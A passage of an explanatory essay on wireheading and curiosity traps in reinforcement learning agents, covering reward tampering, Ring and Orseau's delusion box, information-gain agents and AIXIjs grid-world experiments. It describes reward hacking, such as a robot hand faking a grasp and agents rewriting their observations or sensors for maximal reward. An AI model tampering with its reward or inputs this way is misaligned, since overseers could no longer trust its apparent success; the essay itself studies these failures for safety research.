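The border between the two categories is also less clear than the argument about cures suggests. Africa and Ting list as reward hacking a case where a robot hand moved between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. This looks very similar to Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent putting a picture in front of its camera, which Everitt and colleagues count as tampering with inputs.

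A stronger argument against the comparison is that the standard remedy for agents rewriting their reward would not stop channel-switching. Everitt and colleagues favour agents that judge every future plan by their current reward program. Such an agent has no reason to install a more generous program, because the change earns no reward under the current one. But a curious agent's current program already rewards changing channels. Conversely, a learning-progress bonus would remove the incentive to keep changing channels, but an agent that could write to the place where the bonus is stored would still get more reward by writing a huge number there.

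When an agent wireheads by giving itself false inputs, the remedies overlap with those for channel-switching. One of Everitt and colleagues' solutions is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that knows it has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens doesn't believe a diamond is in front of it. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for changes in its beliefs gains nothing from a picture it knows to be random.

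### A box that rewrites what the agent sees

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They considered idealised agents based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that weighs every computable world it might be in. No real computer could run such an agent, but studying one shows what a goal would lead to if nothing limited the agent's intelligence.

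Each agent has a "delusion box" between it and the world. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box. The world's response passes through this program before the agent observes it, so the agent can give itself any observation.

Ring and Orseau argue that three of their four agents would use the box:

- An agent that seeks reward has the box show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It does so at the latest when its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.
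- An agent that seeks a goal has the box show whatever observations count as reaching that goal, provided this is quicker than reaching it in the world.
- An agent that seeks correct predictions has the box show a simple, repetitive sequence.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge. Its score is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability that it originally gave to everything it has since observed. It therefore does best when it sees things that most of its possible worlds ruled out, which eliminates many of those worlds. The box can't provide such observations for long. The agent learns nothing about the outside world from the output of a program it wrote itself, and using the box hides observations it could learn from. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently. Their argument is informal and is made for a version of the agent that already knows which world it is in.

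Even if the result shows that a curious agent is safe from wireheading, it doesn't show that the agent is safe from the television. This agent would easily get stuck changing channels, because Ring and Orseau treat each possible world as a program with fixed outputs. Under that assumption, a random picture rules out every world that would have shown a different one, so the agent counts each change of channel as new knowledge and can keep gaining it forever.

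The agent that seeks correct predictions has the opposite weakness. It would use the delusion box but have no reason to stay near a television it can't predict. At least among these idealised agents, being vulnerable to one trap doesn't mean being vulnerable to the other.

The two traps differ in where the surprise comes from. An agent can't surprise itself with the output of a program that it wrote and understands, just as the encryption device works only if the agent doesn't already know the key. If the box contained a source of physical randomness, it would work like the television, and the agent that seeks improbable observations would have a reason to use it.

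### Rewarding information instead of surprise

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced a knowledge-seeking agent for worlds that contain chance, and showed that it doesn't treat noise as information. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and gives each a weight, w, according to how probable it is. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write its reward as

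information gain = Ent(w before the observation) − Ent(w after it)

where Ent is entropy, which here measures how undecided the agent is between its hypotheses. They contrast it with two agents that seek entropy in their observations. One, called Shannon, earns −log ξ, where ξ is the probability that the agent's hypotheses together gave to what it has observed. The other, called Square, earns −ξ, which has the same form as the score of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker.

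*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that information gain and Shannon's reward favour the same behaviour in deterministic worlds. They differ when there is chance. For example, an agent might think a button is equally likely to show one of ten pictures at random on each press or to always show picture 3. Before the first press, the expected surprise is 2.42 bits, of which 0.76 bits is information about which kind of button it is and 1.66 bits is noise.

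Now suppose picture 7 appears. This establishes that the button is random, which is 1 bit of information and all there was to learn. From then on, the Shannon agent earns 3.32 bits for every press, while the information-seeking agent earns nothing.

### The agents in a grid world

Aslanides and colleagues built simplified versions of these agents and ran them in small grid mazes. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", which *AIXIjs* describes in more detail, a square next to the starting point produced random observations from a large set. The Shannon and Square agents stayed there and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. The noise depended on where the agent stood, so the square was more like a screen of static than a remote control, but the agent could keep receiving noise by staying still.

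They also compared the agents in a maze without a purpose-built trap. Its only random element was a dispenser, a square that gave a reward three times out of four. The knowledge-seeking agents earned nothing for the reward itself, but they did observe it. *AIXIjs* reports how much of the maze they had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs:

| Agent | Knows the layout but not where the dispenser is | Has to learn about each square separately |
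|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77% | 99% |
| Square | 66% | 87% |
| Shannon | 66% | 73% |

An agent that knows the layout has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. The Square and Shannon agents then stayed at the dispenser, because it was the only place where anything unpredictable happened. The information-seeking agent valued all actions equally, so it wandered at random and visited a few more squares. This difference is not large, since individual runs varied by 20 to 30 percentage points.

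When the agents had to learn about each square separately, the information-seeking agent was clearly better. Some of Shannon's deficit may instead arise because its reward has no upper limit, which interferes with the planning method all the agents used.

In the version of the experiment where the agents knew the layout, Shannon and Square collected more task reward than an agent that was trying to maximise it, because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward. *AIXIjs* does not explain why the reward-seeking agent did poorly. As in Bank Heist, the score alone would not have revealed that two of the agents had stopped exploring.

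These agents could calculate their information gain because they started with a suitable set of hypotheses about a tiny world. An agent with a neural network and a camera can't calculate it exactly, so methods such as disagreement and learning progress approximate it.

*AIXIjs* includes a separate demonstration of wireheading. One square in the maze lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every reward it observes from then on is about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle. This is far more than an ordinary reward of 100, so a reward-seeking agent would choose to alter its sensors. The thesis describes this square only for a reward-seeking agent. An information-seeking agent would probably have reason to visit it once, to find out what it does, but observing the same reward at every step would teach it nothing more.
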